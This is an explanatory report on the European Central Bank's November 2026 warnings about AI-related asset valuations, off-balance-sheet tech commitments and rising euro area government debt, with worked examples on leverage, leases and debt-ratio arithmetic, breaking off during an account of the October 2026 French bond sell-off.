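# The European Central Bank's November 2026 calls to protect the financial system from AI and government-debt risks

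## What the ECB asked for in November 2026

In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) called for stronger protection of the financial system, mainly against a fall in the value of shares and debt tied to artificial intelligence (AI) and against trouble in the government bond market. The ECB is the central bank of the European Union countries that use the euro. It sets their interest rates, supervises their largest banks and reports twice a year on risks to their financial system.

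The ECB made its calls in two steps. On Monday 16 November, its Vice-President, Boris Vujčić, gave the opening address of the 29th Euro Finance Week, a yearly industry gathering in Frankfurt. The ECB published the text as *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). Vujčić spoke by video link, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026). Two days later, the ECB published the November edition of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), with a foreword by Vujčić.

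The speech began with European policymakers' aim of expanding market-based finance, meaning funding that firms raise from investors through shares, bonds and funds instead of bank loans. They blame Europe's failure to match the United States and China in technology on a shortage of money for risky new businesses, and they hope market-based finance will close the gap. According to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026), the fullest press account, Vujčić backed that aim but said a larger role for firms other than banks "must go hand in hand with stronger systemwide safeguards".

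Vujčić, the former governor of the Croatian National Bank, became Vice-President on 1 June 2026 (Frankfurt School, *Boris Vujčić*). A year before his November 2026 appearance, his predecessor, de Guindos, had also used the event to preview a forthcoming Review (*Financial stability in the euro area*, 2025). De Guindos made much the same request, calling for "strengthening the macro-prudential framework for the non-bank sector" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The ECB therefore repeated its general request in November 2026, with more detail and urgency.

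The Review is a long technical report with no legal force. Its stated purpose is to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of risks to the financial system as a whole. The November 2026 edition has chapters on the economy, financial markets, banks and non-banks, and special features on the use of AI in finance, on AI and cybersecurity, and on very large share offerings.

### Why AI and government debt

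Vujčić told the Frankfurt audience that most of the risks in the Review had been on the ECB's list for years, but that AI and government debt stood out "very prominently compared to the situation a year ago". In November 2025 de Guindos had already named high valuations, government-debt risks in some major economies, and loans to firms that tariffs could hurt. In that month's Review, the ECB had also warned of stretched prices in markets that a few companies increasingly dominate. Over the following year, the way AI companies raise money and governments' borrowing costs both changed.

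On AI, Vujčić pointed to the financing of data centres. More of the money now comes from debt, from structures that keep obligations off a company's balance sheet, and from deals in which a chipmaker invests in an AI laboratory that has promised to buy its chips. These arrangements make it hard for outsiders to tell how much demand is real and who would bear a loss. A change of mood about AI could abruptly change what investors will pay for assets. Investors might then withdraw money from funds, which might have to sell assets in a falling market.

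The evidence on sovereign debt is more direct because borrowing costs have already risen. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), citing the Review, reported that long-term government bond yields, the annual return that buyers demand, have reached their highest levels in two decades. Vujčić attributed the rise to higher expected inflation, caused by the jump in energy prices since the war between the United States and Iran began, and to growing doubt about whether some governments can sustain their debts. When yields rise, the prices of existing bonds fall, so their holders take a loss on paper.

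The two risks also reinforce each other. AI companies and governments borrow from the same pool of investors, and Vujčić raised the possibility, without presenting it as a finding, that heavy AI borrowing could push up borrowing costs for everyone else. A month earlier, the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) described an effect in the opposite direction: higher government yields make distant profits worth less today, and AI shares depend heavily on those profits.

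The ECB presented both dangers as risks, not forecasts. The title of its press release for the Review, *Risks from AI valuations, fiscal imbalances and geoeconomic tensions* (2026), added a third, the use of trade and energy as political weapons. But the ECB noted that government bond markets had continued to work in an orderly way, and it judged banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks, as quoted in The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). It was more concerned about parts of the non-bank sector, where it called the safeguards "less developed".

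### The terms behind the calls

A bank takes deposits and lends the money out. If a saver deposits €1,000, the bank owes that saver €1,000 whatever happens to its loans. Non-banks are other financial firms, such as investment funds, hedge funds, insurers and pension funds. A saver who puts €1,000 in an investment fund owns a share of the fund's holdings, and that share may be worth €900 next month.

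Liquidity is how easily something can be turned into cash quickly without accepting a bad price. A family with a valuable house and an empty current account is wealthy but illiquid. An open-ended fund lets investors withdraw their money at set intervals, often daily, so it can get into the same position if it holds bonds that take weeks to sell at a good price. This is usually called liquidity mismatch.

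Leverage is the use of borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else) to hold more assets than one could buy with one's own money. Most home buyers use it. Someone who buys a €200,000 flat with €20,000 of savings and a mortgage loses half of those savings if the price of the flat falls by 5%.

Hedge funds, which serve professional investors and face few restrictions, often borrow through repo. A repo is a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back later. The haircut is the gap between the security's value and the amount lent, and it helps protect the lender if the borrower doesn't buy the security back. A lender who hands over €98 against a bond worth €100 applies a haircut of 2%.

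The size of the haircut limits a fund's leverage, and a haircut of zero sets no limit. At 2%, a fund needs €2 of its own money for every €100 of bonds, so it can hold bonds worth 50 times its own money. At 5%, it needs €5 and can hold only 20 times its own money.

Margin is cash or securities that a trader must deposit to cover possible losses on a position. The trader may have to add more each day that prices move the wrong way.

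Macroprudential policy means rules that protect the financial system as a whole, not just individual firms. It is like a theatre's fire code. Each person does well to leave a smoky theatre quickly, but the doors jam if everyone leaves at once, so the code has to plan for the crowd. In finance, the similar danger is that a large number of funds sell the same bonds on the same day, even if each has a sensible reason to sell.

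### What the ECB asked of whom

The ECB made its requests about particular kinds of fund in the speech and those about banks and governments in the Review. Both covered the rules for non-banks in general. The ECB recommended that authorities keep banks' existing capital buffers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). A capital buffer is owners' money that a bank must hold above its minimum and that authorities can let it use up in bad times. The ECB also wanted to keep borrower-based rules, which limit how much a household can borrow against its income or its home.

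| Who is addressed | What the ECB asked | How firm the wording is | Who could enact it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended funds | Match withdrawal terms better to the time it takes to sell the assets | "Should", in Morningstar's paraphrase | Fund managers on their own; the Commission, Parliament and Council for new duties; national supervisors to enforce them |
| Money market funds (holders of short-term debt that investors use much like a cash account) | Build larger liquidity buffers that funds can really use under stress | "Should", in the same paraphrase | Fund managers on their own; the Commission, Parliament and Council by changing the Money Market Funds Regulation |
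| Hedge funds, through their regulators | Leverage limits, minimum margins or haircut requirements | "Considering", in Vujčić's own words | The Commission, Parliament and Council for new EU-wide rules; national supervisors to apply them |
| The non-bank framework as a whole | Judge the rules by their effect on the whole system and on market liquidity | "Must" in the speech and "needed" in the Review, with little detail | The Commission, Parliament and Council |
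| Banks, through national authorities | Keep capital buffers and borrower-based rules | A recommendation, with room to adjust | National macroprudential authorities; the ECB can add to some buffers |
| Governments | Fiscal consolidation: spending cuts or tax rises that reduce the deficit | "Overdue", with no amount or date in the foreword | National governments and parliaments |

The difference between "should" and "considering" matters most for hedge funds. Vujčić spoke of "considering leverage limits, minimum margins or haircut requirements", which asks authorities to study these tools but leaves open which, if any, to adopt. The title *ECB calls for hedge fund leverage limits and tougher margin safeguards* (Jakubowski, 2026) omits that qualification. Vujčić also joined the tools with "or", and since a higher haircut already limits leverage, a regulator might reasonably choose only one.

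The requests for investment funds and money market funds were plainer, although "should" is the reporter's verb and may be a little firmer or softer than the original. Fund managers can lengthen notice periods or hold more cash immediately, within existing rules and their funds' own terms. The hedge fund request is different because no hedge fund can set a minimum haircut for the whole market.

The ECB used its strongest language for its least specific requests. It said that safeguards "must" accompany the growth of non-banks, and one section title in the Review includes the words "macroprudential lens is needed across the NBFI policy framework" (NBFI stands for non-bank financial intermediation). Neither statement specifies what legislation should contain. The foreword's statement that "fiscal consolidation is overdue" is blunt for a central bank, but it does not identify which governments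 should act first or how much they should consolidate.

The ECB also wanted faster progress on the savings and investments union, the EU's project to join up its national capital markets, as EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reported. This request is not in the table because it concerns growth as much as safety. Vujčić wanted more market-based finance with better protection around it, and the union addresses the first part.

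### What the ECB can do itself

The ECB can do very little of this itself. It has the most power over banks, because it supervises the largest ones directly and can raise certain buffers above the level a national authority has chosen, though it cannot lower them. Even with banks, it mostly asks national authorities to act. Newsquawk's *ECB Paper* summarised a statement in which the Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body, called on national authorities to maintain the resilience of the banking system. Those authorities then decide what to do. Croatia, for example, will raise one of its buffers from 2% to 2.25% in October 2027. National law governs borrower-based rules.

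The ECB has no comparable authority over funds. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes fund law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt it. National authorities supervise most funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tries to keep their standards aligned. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported on the idea of giving ESMA a stronger "convergence role" for large asset managers that work across borders.

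Lawmakers must consult the ECB on proposals in its field, but its opinions do not bind them. It also gives advice unprompted. The Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries) has recommended a specific macroprudential tool against liquidity mismatch in open-ended funds, system-wide stress tests, and better data sharing, according to A&O Shearman's *Eurosystem report on strengthening the macroprudential framework for NBFI*. Vujčić can also work through the European Systemic Risk Board, where he sits on the General Board. This EU body can send formal recommendations to authorities, which must act on them or explain why they will not.

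Parliament and the ECB can both press for a new law on money market funds, but the Commission has to propose it. The European Parliament (2026) called on the Commission to reform the Money Market Funds Regulation, citing recommendations from the European Systemic Risk Board and ESMA. But the European Commission's *New measures to enhance the EU's money market funds framework* (2026), published in May, concluded that the rules "continue to function well overall" and offered extra guidance. The CSSF, which supervises Luxembourg's funds, referred the industry to that guidance in its *European Commission report on the adequacy of the Money Market Funds Regulation* (2026). In November, Vujčić still asked for larger buffers.

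The EU already has draft legislation for other funds. On 4 December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the two main EU fund directives, one for ordinary retail funds and one for the managers of alternative funds such as hedge funds (Riedl, *European Commission publishes package for further capital market integration*). By October 2026 the Council had agreed its position on the package, according to the Frankfurt research institute SAFE (2026). Parliament and Council must agree on a single text before anything becomes law, so the rules were still open to change when the ECB gave its advice, but it was late to add a wholly new subject.

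The ECB has even less control over budgets. Governments propose them and national parliaments vote on them, so the ECB can only say publicly that fiscal consolidation is overdue.

The one instrument the ECB controls is access to the central bank. Its Governing Council decides which firms may deal with it directly, and at present its regular lending goes to banks. On 18 November, *Vujcic* (Bentzien, 2026) reported Vice-President Vujčić's view that opening the ECB's balance sheet to non-banks could come up for discussion again. Access could give a fund cash in a crisis without a fire sale. It could also encourage funds to hold less cash of their own, the opposite of what Vujčić had asked of money market funds two days earlier.

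## How an AI sell-off would reach euro area investors

The safeguards that Vujčić asked for are meant for the case where AI companies earn less than investors expect. Investors have bid up these companies' shares because they expect profits to grow very fast, and the companies have begun to borrow heavily to build the data centres that those profits require. If profits disappoint, the companies' shares and bonds could fall together, and European funds, insurers and pension funds would lose money on both.

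ECB President Lagarde (2026) described much of this chain in a 6 November letter to two members of the European Parliament. In her view, a sell-off would reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and contagion (selling that spreads from one market to another), because euro area holders' exposure to AI-related debt "remains low for now". The Review, published twelve days later, gave debt more prominence. The two accounts are compatible because shares are the larger danger today, while the danger from debt is growing quickly.

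### What share prices assume

According to Lagarde, analysts expect earnings per share in the technology part of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to grow by around 45% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, they would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five.

Share prices can therefore fall a long way without any company failing. Suppose investors price a share in proportion to the profit they expect the company to make three years from now. If they had expected profit to triple and now expect it only to double, the price would fall by about a third, even though the company would still be growing much faster than most.

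Lagarde said a cheaper open-source model, which anyone can download and run, could cause such a disappointment by forcing AI companies to cut their prices. Shortages of energy, chips or grid connections could also cause one by delaying the companies' plans. She also pointed to investors' reactions to recent weak results and spending announcements from large American technology firms, which suggest that investors are quick to reconsider.

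Many professionals share this worry. In September and October, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), surveyed 23 contacts at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms. The sample was very small, but 87% listed AI among the main threats to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

### Building with borrowed money

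Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that run data centres on a very large scale, are doing much of the building. Their strong cash flows limited their need to borrow until this year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Colliander's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (2026), a Swedish account of the Review, reported that most of them spent more on AI infrastructure in 2026 than their businesses brought in. Hyperscalers have sold more than $200 billion of bonds this year in the American market alone, which puts them level with financial companies as the largest issuers there.

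The Fed's figures show that borrowing for advanced computing rose from less than 6% of the investment-grade debt issued by American non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% this year, according to Lichtenberg. Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe. An investor who buys a broad mix of new corporate bonds is now lending a good part of the money to the AI build-out, perhaps without intending to.

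The ECB was more concerned about big technology firms' off-balance-sheet commitments than about their bonds, which appear in their accounts as debt. An off-balance-sheet commitment is a binding promise of future payment that accounting rules do not record as debt. The ECB estimated that these firms had "total off-balance-sheet commitments of more than USD 4 trillion" in the second quarter of 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The estimate covers eight companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

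The Fed had published its own count, of more than $3 trillion, on 13 November. It included the other seven companies but left out Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models. The two central banks also used different methods. Anthropic's inclusion in the ECB's count probably explains part of the gap, since an AI laboratory obtains its computing power through large contracts, but the published totals don't show how much.

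The Fed's total has two parts. More than $1 trillion consists of leases that the companies have signed but that have not yet started. More than $2 trillion consists of take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods, and of guarantees that an asset will keep a certain value. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' own filings and came to $3.18 trillion:

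| Type of promise | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion |

Both headline figures are easy to misread as hidden debt. The Fed added up payments at face value, however far in the future they fall. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, but is worth about $11.5 billion today at an interest rate of 6%. The companies will also get something for most of the money, such as chips, electricity or the use of a building. Some of the contracts may have little to do with AI, since Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase commitments includes contracts for content.

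For these reasons the Fed called its figures "not directly comparable" with recorded debt. The ECB was less cautious and described its total as "well in excess" of the companies' balance-sheet liabilities. The Fed's caution seems more appropriate, because the totals are a poor measure of how much the companies could lose, even if they show fairly well how much the companies have promised.

### One data-centre lease

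Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre for Meta in Louisiana, is an example of one of these promises. A joint venture 80% owned by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, built the site, and Meta did not put the full debt on its own books. The bonds had an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%, according to Lichtenberg.

Meta has agreed to pay rent on the buildings and has guaranteed their value at the end of the lease, as Cape Fear Advisors explained. In deals of this kind, the owner borrows against the tenant's promises. The lenders may be banks, bond investors or private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the public bond market. They look mainly at whether the tenant can pay, so they are relying on Meta even though it isn't the borrower.

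Under American accounting rules, a company puts such a lease on its balance sheet only when the building comes into use. Until then, outsiders have to look for it in the notes to the accounts. The guarantee can stay off the balance sheet for longer. Meta has said that payments under it "are not probable" and has recorded no liability for it.

If demand for AI falls short the month before the building opens, Meta still owes the rent. The lenders get their money as long as Meta can pay, and Meta's shareholders take the first loss because the rent comes out of smaller profits. Meta also has to add the lease to its balance sheet just as those profits shrink. Lichtenberg reported that the ECB is concerned this would happen with many leases, gradually moving the debt behind the AI build-out onto the companies' own books while earnings disappointed. Credit ratings would suffer, and bond prices could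 fall even if no one missed a payment.

Colliander, citing the Review, reported that much of the debt runs for longer than the useful life of the equipment it finances, especially advanced chips. A company could still be paying for chips that it has already replaced.

Meta is a creditworthy tenant, but other projects depend on younger companies with weaker credit, and a large technology firm often backs them with a lease or a guarantee. According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending vehicles hold the riskier parts of the resulting debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that investors struggle to see where the risk lies, and that this opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". Investors who can't tell safe data-centre bonds from risky ones may sell both.

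### One circular deal

In a circular deal, a company provides the money that its customer spends on its products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI laboratory. The laboratory uses the $10 billion to buy the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker can report $10 billion of sales and a profit of $7 billion, but no money has come in from anyone else. It has $3 billion less cash than before, plus a stake in the laboratory.

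This can be a sensible arrangement. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and the chipmaker does well if the laboratory finds enough paying customers. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses the value of its stake and the laboratory's future orders at the same time.

Real deals often go through an intermediary, such as a cloud provider that buys the chips and rents them to the laboratory. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, owns stakes in the laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The ECB wrote that deals in which chipmakers finance purchases "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". Investors who value a company by its expected revenue will pay a price that partly reflects the company's own spending.

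A chipmaker can also support a customer without providing cash. In August Nvidia guaranteed payments of up to $105 billion at a campus that SB Energy is building in Ohio, where OpenAI is to be a tenant, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Nvidia pays only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make good a missed payment, and the maximum declines over 20 years. The rebuilt total stops at about the end of June and so excludes this guarantee, which is almost as large as all the guarantees in that total combined. Including it would raise guarantees from about 4% of the total to about 7%. The ECB's figure is also for the second quarter, so it presumably excludes the guarantee too.

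Stakes in AI laboratories affect reported profits as well. Alphabet and Amazon own part of Anthropic, and the ECB noted that "other income" in their accounts comes from revaluing those stakes. When investors value Anthropic more highly, the two companies can report higher earnings without receiving any cash. A fall in Anthropic's value would cut their reported earnings, probably when investors were already nervous about AI.

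### How Europeans come to own the risk

Shares are the most direct link. American technology and AI companies make up between 16% and 26% of the shares that euro area non-banks hold, according to Colliander. If those companies' shares fell by 40%, a fund at the low end of that range would lose about 6% of its share portfolio and one at the high end about 10%, even if all other shares held their price. Other shares would probably fall too, since the ECB expected a change of mood about AI to spread.

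Many savers are exposed to AI shares without having chosen to be, because they own funds that copy a share index. An index gives the most weight to the companies with the highest market value, so AI shares make up more of the fund as their prices rise. The ECB referred to "extreme market concentration in U.S. technology and AI-related firms", according to Xinhua.

Large initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the general public for the first time, add to these holdings. Colliander reported that ECB staff estimated American IPOs would raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025. Relative to the size of the American economy, that would exceed the peak of the dotcom era. SpaceX went public in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, the day after the ECB published the Review. Anthropic's sale raised about $81 billion, and the Associated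 Press described it as the biggest on record.

The ECB saw two reasons for concern. First, waves of IPOs have often coincided with stock market peaks, which makes sense because founders and early investors prefer to sell when prices are high. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) summarised the warning as one about "late-cycle exuberance". Second, a large offering can pass risks that nobody has measured from early investors, who tend to know the company well, to people who know it less well, including ordinary savers. Index funds may have to buy the shares once the company joins their index, whatever the price.

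The history is only a rough guide, though, because an IPO wave can come well before a market peak, and a handful of very large companies account for much of this one. Selling shares also has an advantage over borrowing, since a company never has to repay its shareholders. A company that raises money through an IPO can build with less debt, and it has to publish regular accounts afterwards. The AI share offerings that worry the ECB could therefore ease its worries about AI debt.

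Euro-denominated bonds are the newer link between big technology companies and euro area investors. Alphabet announced a €6 billion bond sale on 2 November, according to Marketplace's *Why Alphabet and other big tech firms are raising money in euros* (2026). By July, five large American technology companies had already doubled their debt to $350 billion and were turning to European investors, according to *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026). The ECB released a box on the subject, *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026), a day before the rest of the Review.

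Hyperscalers still have a modest amount of euro bonds outstanding, which the ECB put at around €40 billion in August. But these bonds are concentrated in long maturities. Hyperscalers now account for almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to run, according to Colliander. Insurers and pension funds are natural buyers of such bonds because they have to make payments far into the future.

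Long bonds also lose more value than short ones when investors demand a higher return. If the required yield rises from 4% to 5%, a bond that pays 4% of its face value a year loses about 10% of its price with 15 years left, and less than 3% with three. Investors have begun to demand higher yields from the hyperscalers than from other companies with the same credit rating, especially on longer bonds. The ECB took this as a possible sign that investors find the ratings too generous.

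Lagarde wrote that euro area investors had so far absorbed the new bonds "smoothly", with only small and temporary effects on similar corporate bonds. ECB economists had warned in August that the new bonds might eventually raise governments' borrowing costs, according to Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe*, but Lagarde found no significant effect yet. She expected such borrowing to grow substantially and involve many more companies, so her finding that exposure is low may not hold for long.

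Borrowing makes any of these losses larger. In July the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed when its leveraged bets on AI went wrong, and the assets it managed shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion, as Colliander reported. An ordinary investment fund with little debt would lose far less, but its investors would see the loss in the price of their holdings, often the same day, and some would ask for their money back.

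### The dotcom and subprime comparisons

Lichtenberg reported that the speed with which AI companies have turned to borrowing reminded the ECB of both the dotcom and subprime bubbles. The ECB did not call AI a bubble. The two earlier episodes were quite different. In the late 1990s investors paid enormous prices for internet companies, many of them unprofitable, and share prices collapsed from 2000. In the 2000s American lenders gave mortgages to people who could not afford them, and banks sold the loans on in highly rated securities. When borrowers stopped paying, the losses nearly brought down the banking system.

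*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a box in the Review by six ECB economists, makes the comparison with subprime lending in some detail. According to Lichtenberg, it points to debt-like commitments that companies don't record as debt, revenue that flows back to whoever paid it, doubtful credit ratings, loans that last longer than the assets they pay for, and leverage outside banks.

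Unrecorded debt is probably the closest match. Before 2008 the American bank Citigroup kept assets in separate vehicles off its balance sheet. In December 2007 it said it would take back $49 billion of them to prevent rating downgrades and forced sales. A technology company could likewise turn out to have obligations that its investors had overlooked. But its leases would appear on the balance sheet one by one as buildings opened, which would give investors more time to adjust than Citigroup's had.

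The biggest difference from the subprime years is the borrowers. A household with a subprime mortgage could often repay it only by selling the house or taking out a new loan. Microsoft and Alphabet have large, profitable businesses apart from AI, and could cut their spending if they had to. The comparison works better for AI laboratories and small data-centre developers, which depend on new outside funding. Their failure would also affect the large companies, which are connected to them through leases and guarantees.

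The construction of data centres more closely resembles the dotcom years. Telecoms companies laid far more cable in the 1990s than their customers then needed, and many went bankrupt. Investment in data centres may soon outpace that boom, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. The AI boom looks worse in one respect, because advanced chips lose their value within years, while cable stayed useful for decades, so later companies could buy it cheaply and use it.

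The best argument against calling AI a bubble is that share prices fell over the past year relative to the profits analysts expect, because analysts raised their forecasts, as 樊 also reported. In the dotcom years, investors often had no profits to point to. That difference is real, but the argument depends on the forecasts, which the ECB warns may be too high. If the profits do not arrive, shares that look reasonably priced today will have been overpriced.

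Cape Fear Advisors made a narrower objection, that people read too much danger into the Fed's $3 trillion figure. Most of it consists of the seven companies' own leases and orders, and a guarantee costs nothing unless another company fails first. The firm still accepted the Fed's main point, that the largest technology companies could end up absorbing other companies' losses.

For euro area investors, the dotcom crash is currently a more useful guide than the global financial crisis, because most of their exposure is through shares. European banks held many of the American mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008, but the ECB judged that a fall in AI-related assets would have no material direct effect on euro area banks. The first losses would fall on funds, insurers and pension funds, and through them on savers. American banks have more at stake. The Fed puts the largest banks' exposure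 to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities at close to $1 trillion, although much of that is ordinary lending to sound companies.

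## Government debt and the call for fiscal consolidation

Holders of government bonds have lost money on paper this year. The ECB wrote in the Review that "debt levels are high in many advanced economies, including some euro area countries". Xinhua reported that the ECB also projected that long-term yields, already at a two-decade high, would rise further in the coming years. The ECB said fiscal consolidation was overdue and had become more important because leveraged investors who react quickly to news hold a growing share of the debt.

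### Debt, deficits and yields in late 2026

Economists usually compare a government's debt with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year. The debt and deficit figures below come from Eurostat's *Government debt at 88.8% of GDP in euro area* (2026) and *Seasonally adjusted government deficit at 3.3% of GDP in the euro area* (2026), except the German debt ratio, which is approximate and a year older. The yields are market quotes from *欧债收益率集体下跌，英国10年期国债收益率跌7.5个基点* (2026), a bulletin in the Chinese financial daily 每日经济新闻.

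| | Debt, mid-2026 (% of GDP) | Deficit, second quarter of 2026 (% of GDP) | Ten-year yield, 20 November | Spread over Germany (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 88.8 | 3.3 | – | – |
| France | 119.1 | 5.1 | 4.87% | 1.57 |
| Italy | 139.9 | 3.2 | 4.40% | 1.10 |
| Germany | low 60s (2025) | 4.1 | 3.30% | – |

Italy owes more than France relative to its economy, yet France pays more to borrow. Investors seem to care about whether a country's debt is rising as well as how large it is. France's debt-to-GDP ratio rose by 3.7 percentage points in a year. Two Deutsche Bank strategists pointed out in Morningstar's *French bonds are suffering through its worst decade since 1803* (2026) that France's ratio was about the same as Germany's in 2008. Italy's ratio has been stable for over a decade apart from the pandemic.

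Germany's deficit grew from 2.4% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025 to 4.1% a year later, but Germany started with much less debt. Greece still has the highest debt ratio in the EU, at 140.8% of GDP, but the ratio fell by 11.2 percentage points over the year. Greece's budget surplus of about 2% of GDP explains only a small part of the fall. The rest must come from nominal GDP growth and perhaps from early repayment of loans out of cash reserves.

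The European Commission's *Autumn 2026 Economic Forecast shows continued growth amid higher inflation* (2026) forecast that the euro area deficit would rise from 3.5% of GDP in 2026 to 3.6% in 2027 and 3.8% in 2028. On current plans, therefore, the euro area as a whole will not consolidate. According to Xinhua's *EU economy shows resilience, but inflation, risks cloud outlook* (2026), the Commission attributed the 2026 increase in the EU deficit to defence spending, interest costs and help with energy bills. It expected EU governments to spend 2.4% of GDP on interest in 2028, the most in over a decade.

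### Why borrowing costs rose

The war between the United States and Iran has kept most of the usual energy traffic out of the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for the Gulf's oil. Brent crude rose above $100 a barrel in October, and European gas traded at more than three times its late-February price, according to the European Commission. The Commission forecast euro area inflation of 3.2% this year and 3.1% next year. Someone who lends to a government for ten years at a fixed rate loses purchasing power if prices rise faster than expected, so lenders have demanded higher interest rates.

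Central banks have raised interest rates in response to inflation, or are preparing to. This also pushes up long-term yields, which partly reflect the short-term rates investors expect over the life of a bond. In late November, investors expected the ECB to raise rates in December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026).

When the ECB published the May edition of its report, de Guindos warned that the energy shock could "challenge debt servicing capacities", according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns of elevated financial stability risks amid geoeconomic shock* (2026). By November Vujčić was also blaming doubts about debt sustainability and warning that expensive borrowing and slow growth could "rekindle concerns in highly indebted countries", Morningstar reported.

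The risk also depends on who holds the debt. A pension fund that plans to keep a bond until it matures can ignore a temporary fall in its price, but a fund that bought the bond with borrowed money may have to sell, which lowers the price further. The ECB warned about these "news-sensitive, leveraged investors", though its own policy contributed to their presence in the market. It and the national central banks bought government bonds on a huge scale from 2015, and by the end of 2024 they had completely stopped replacing those that matured, so private investors have had to hold more of the debt.

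The German yield helps to separate these causes. Investors regard German bonds as the safest in the euro area, so a rise in the German yield mostly reflects inflation and expected interest rates. Doubts about another government widen the spread between its yield and Germany's.

### How a debt ratio grows

A government's debt ratio can rise even in a year when it covers all its ordinary spending with taxes, because it still has to pay interest. The standard formula is:

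**change in the debt ratio = (r − g) / (1 + g) × last year's debt ratio − primary balance**

Here r is the average interest rate on all the government's debt, and g is the rate of GDP growth, including inflation. The primary balance is revenue minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP. The formula leaves out one-off items such as the sale of a state company.

Suppose a country has debt of 115% of GDP and pays 3.5% interest on average while its economy grows by 2.5% in money terms. Interest raises the debt from 115 to about 119 while GDP grows from 100 to 102.5, so the debt ratio rises to about 116.1%. The formula gives the same increase of about 1.1 percentage points (0.01 / 1.025 × 115). The country therefore needs a primary surplus of about 1.1% of GDP to keep its debt ratio steady, and a larger one to reduce it.

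The r in the formula is an average over old and new bonds, so it moves much more slowly than market yields. Suppose the same country pays 2% on its existing debt, an eighth of which falls due each year, and market yields jump to 5% and stay there. In the first year it replaces one eighth of its bonds, and its average rate rises to just under 2.4%. The extra interest comes to about 0.4% of GDP. Only in the fourth year does the average reach the 3.5% of the example above, and by then the extra cost is 1.7% of GDP a year. After eight years it is almost 3.5%. (Short-term debt, and bonds with payments linked to inflation, become more expensive sooner.)

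This delay gives governments time to adjust and is the main reason that a bad month in the bond market does not bankrupt them. It also makes the problem easy to put off, because a jump in yields adds little to the next year's budget. Later governments will still be paying the higher interest on bonds sold during the jump, long after yields have come down.

A quicker way to test whether a country's debt ratio will rise is to look at its overall deficit, which includes interest. If GDP grows by 2.5% in nominal terms, a country can run a deficit of about 2.4% of its debt without raising its debt-to-GDP ratio. For France, that is a deficit of 2.9% of GDP. Its actual deficit is 5.1%, so its ratio should rise by a little over two points a year. The French finance ministry projects a similar rise, from 119.3% this year to 121.7% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *France's public debt rises to 119 pct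 of GDP in Q2* (2026). To stabilize the ratio, France would need an annual deficit about €65 billion smaller.

On the same assumption, Italy could run a deficit of 3.4%, slightly larger than its current one, but it has little margin because a small fall in growth would make its debt ratio rise again. Germany's ratio would climb faster than France's, though Germany can sustain that for some years.

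Inflation normally helps a government in debt by raising nominal GDP growth (g), which lowers the ratio of debt to GDP. Euro area inflation is above 3%, but it helps less than usual because much of it comes from imported oil and gas, and GDP counts only what a country produces. Higher energy prices raise households' bills and the interest rates that lenders ask for, but do much less to raise the money value of European output.

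### The French sell-off of October 2026

The sell-off was worldwide at first. At the start of October, French ten-year yields reached their highest level since 2002, British thirty-year yields passed 6% for the first time since 1998, and the American ten-year yield hit a 24-year high, according to Euronews' *Bond rout pauses after French and UK yields hit decades-long highs* (2026). Markets then steadied, but French bonds soon fell again. The French ten-year yield passed 5% on 21 October, as Euronews' *French government 10-year bond yield tops 5% for first time since 2002* (2026) reported, and reached 5.14% the next day.

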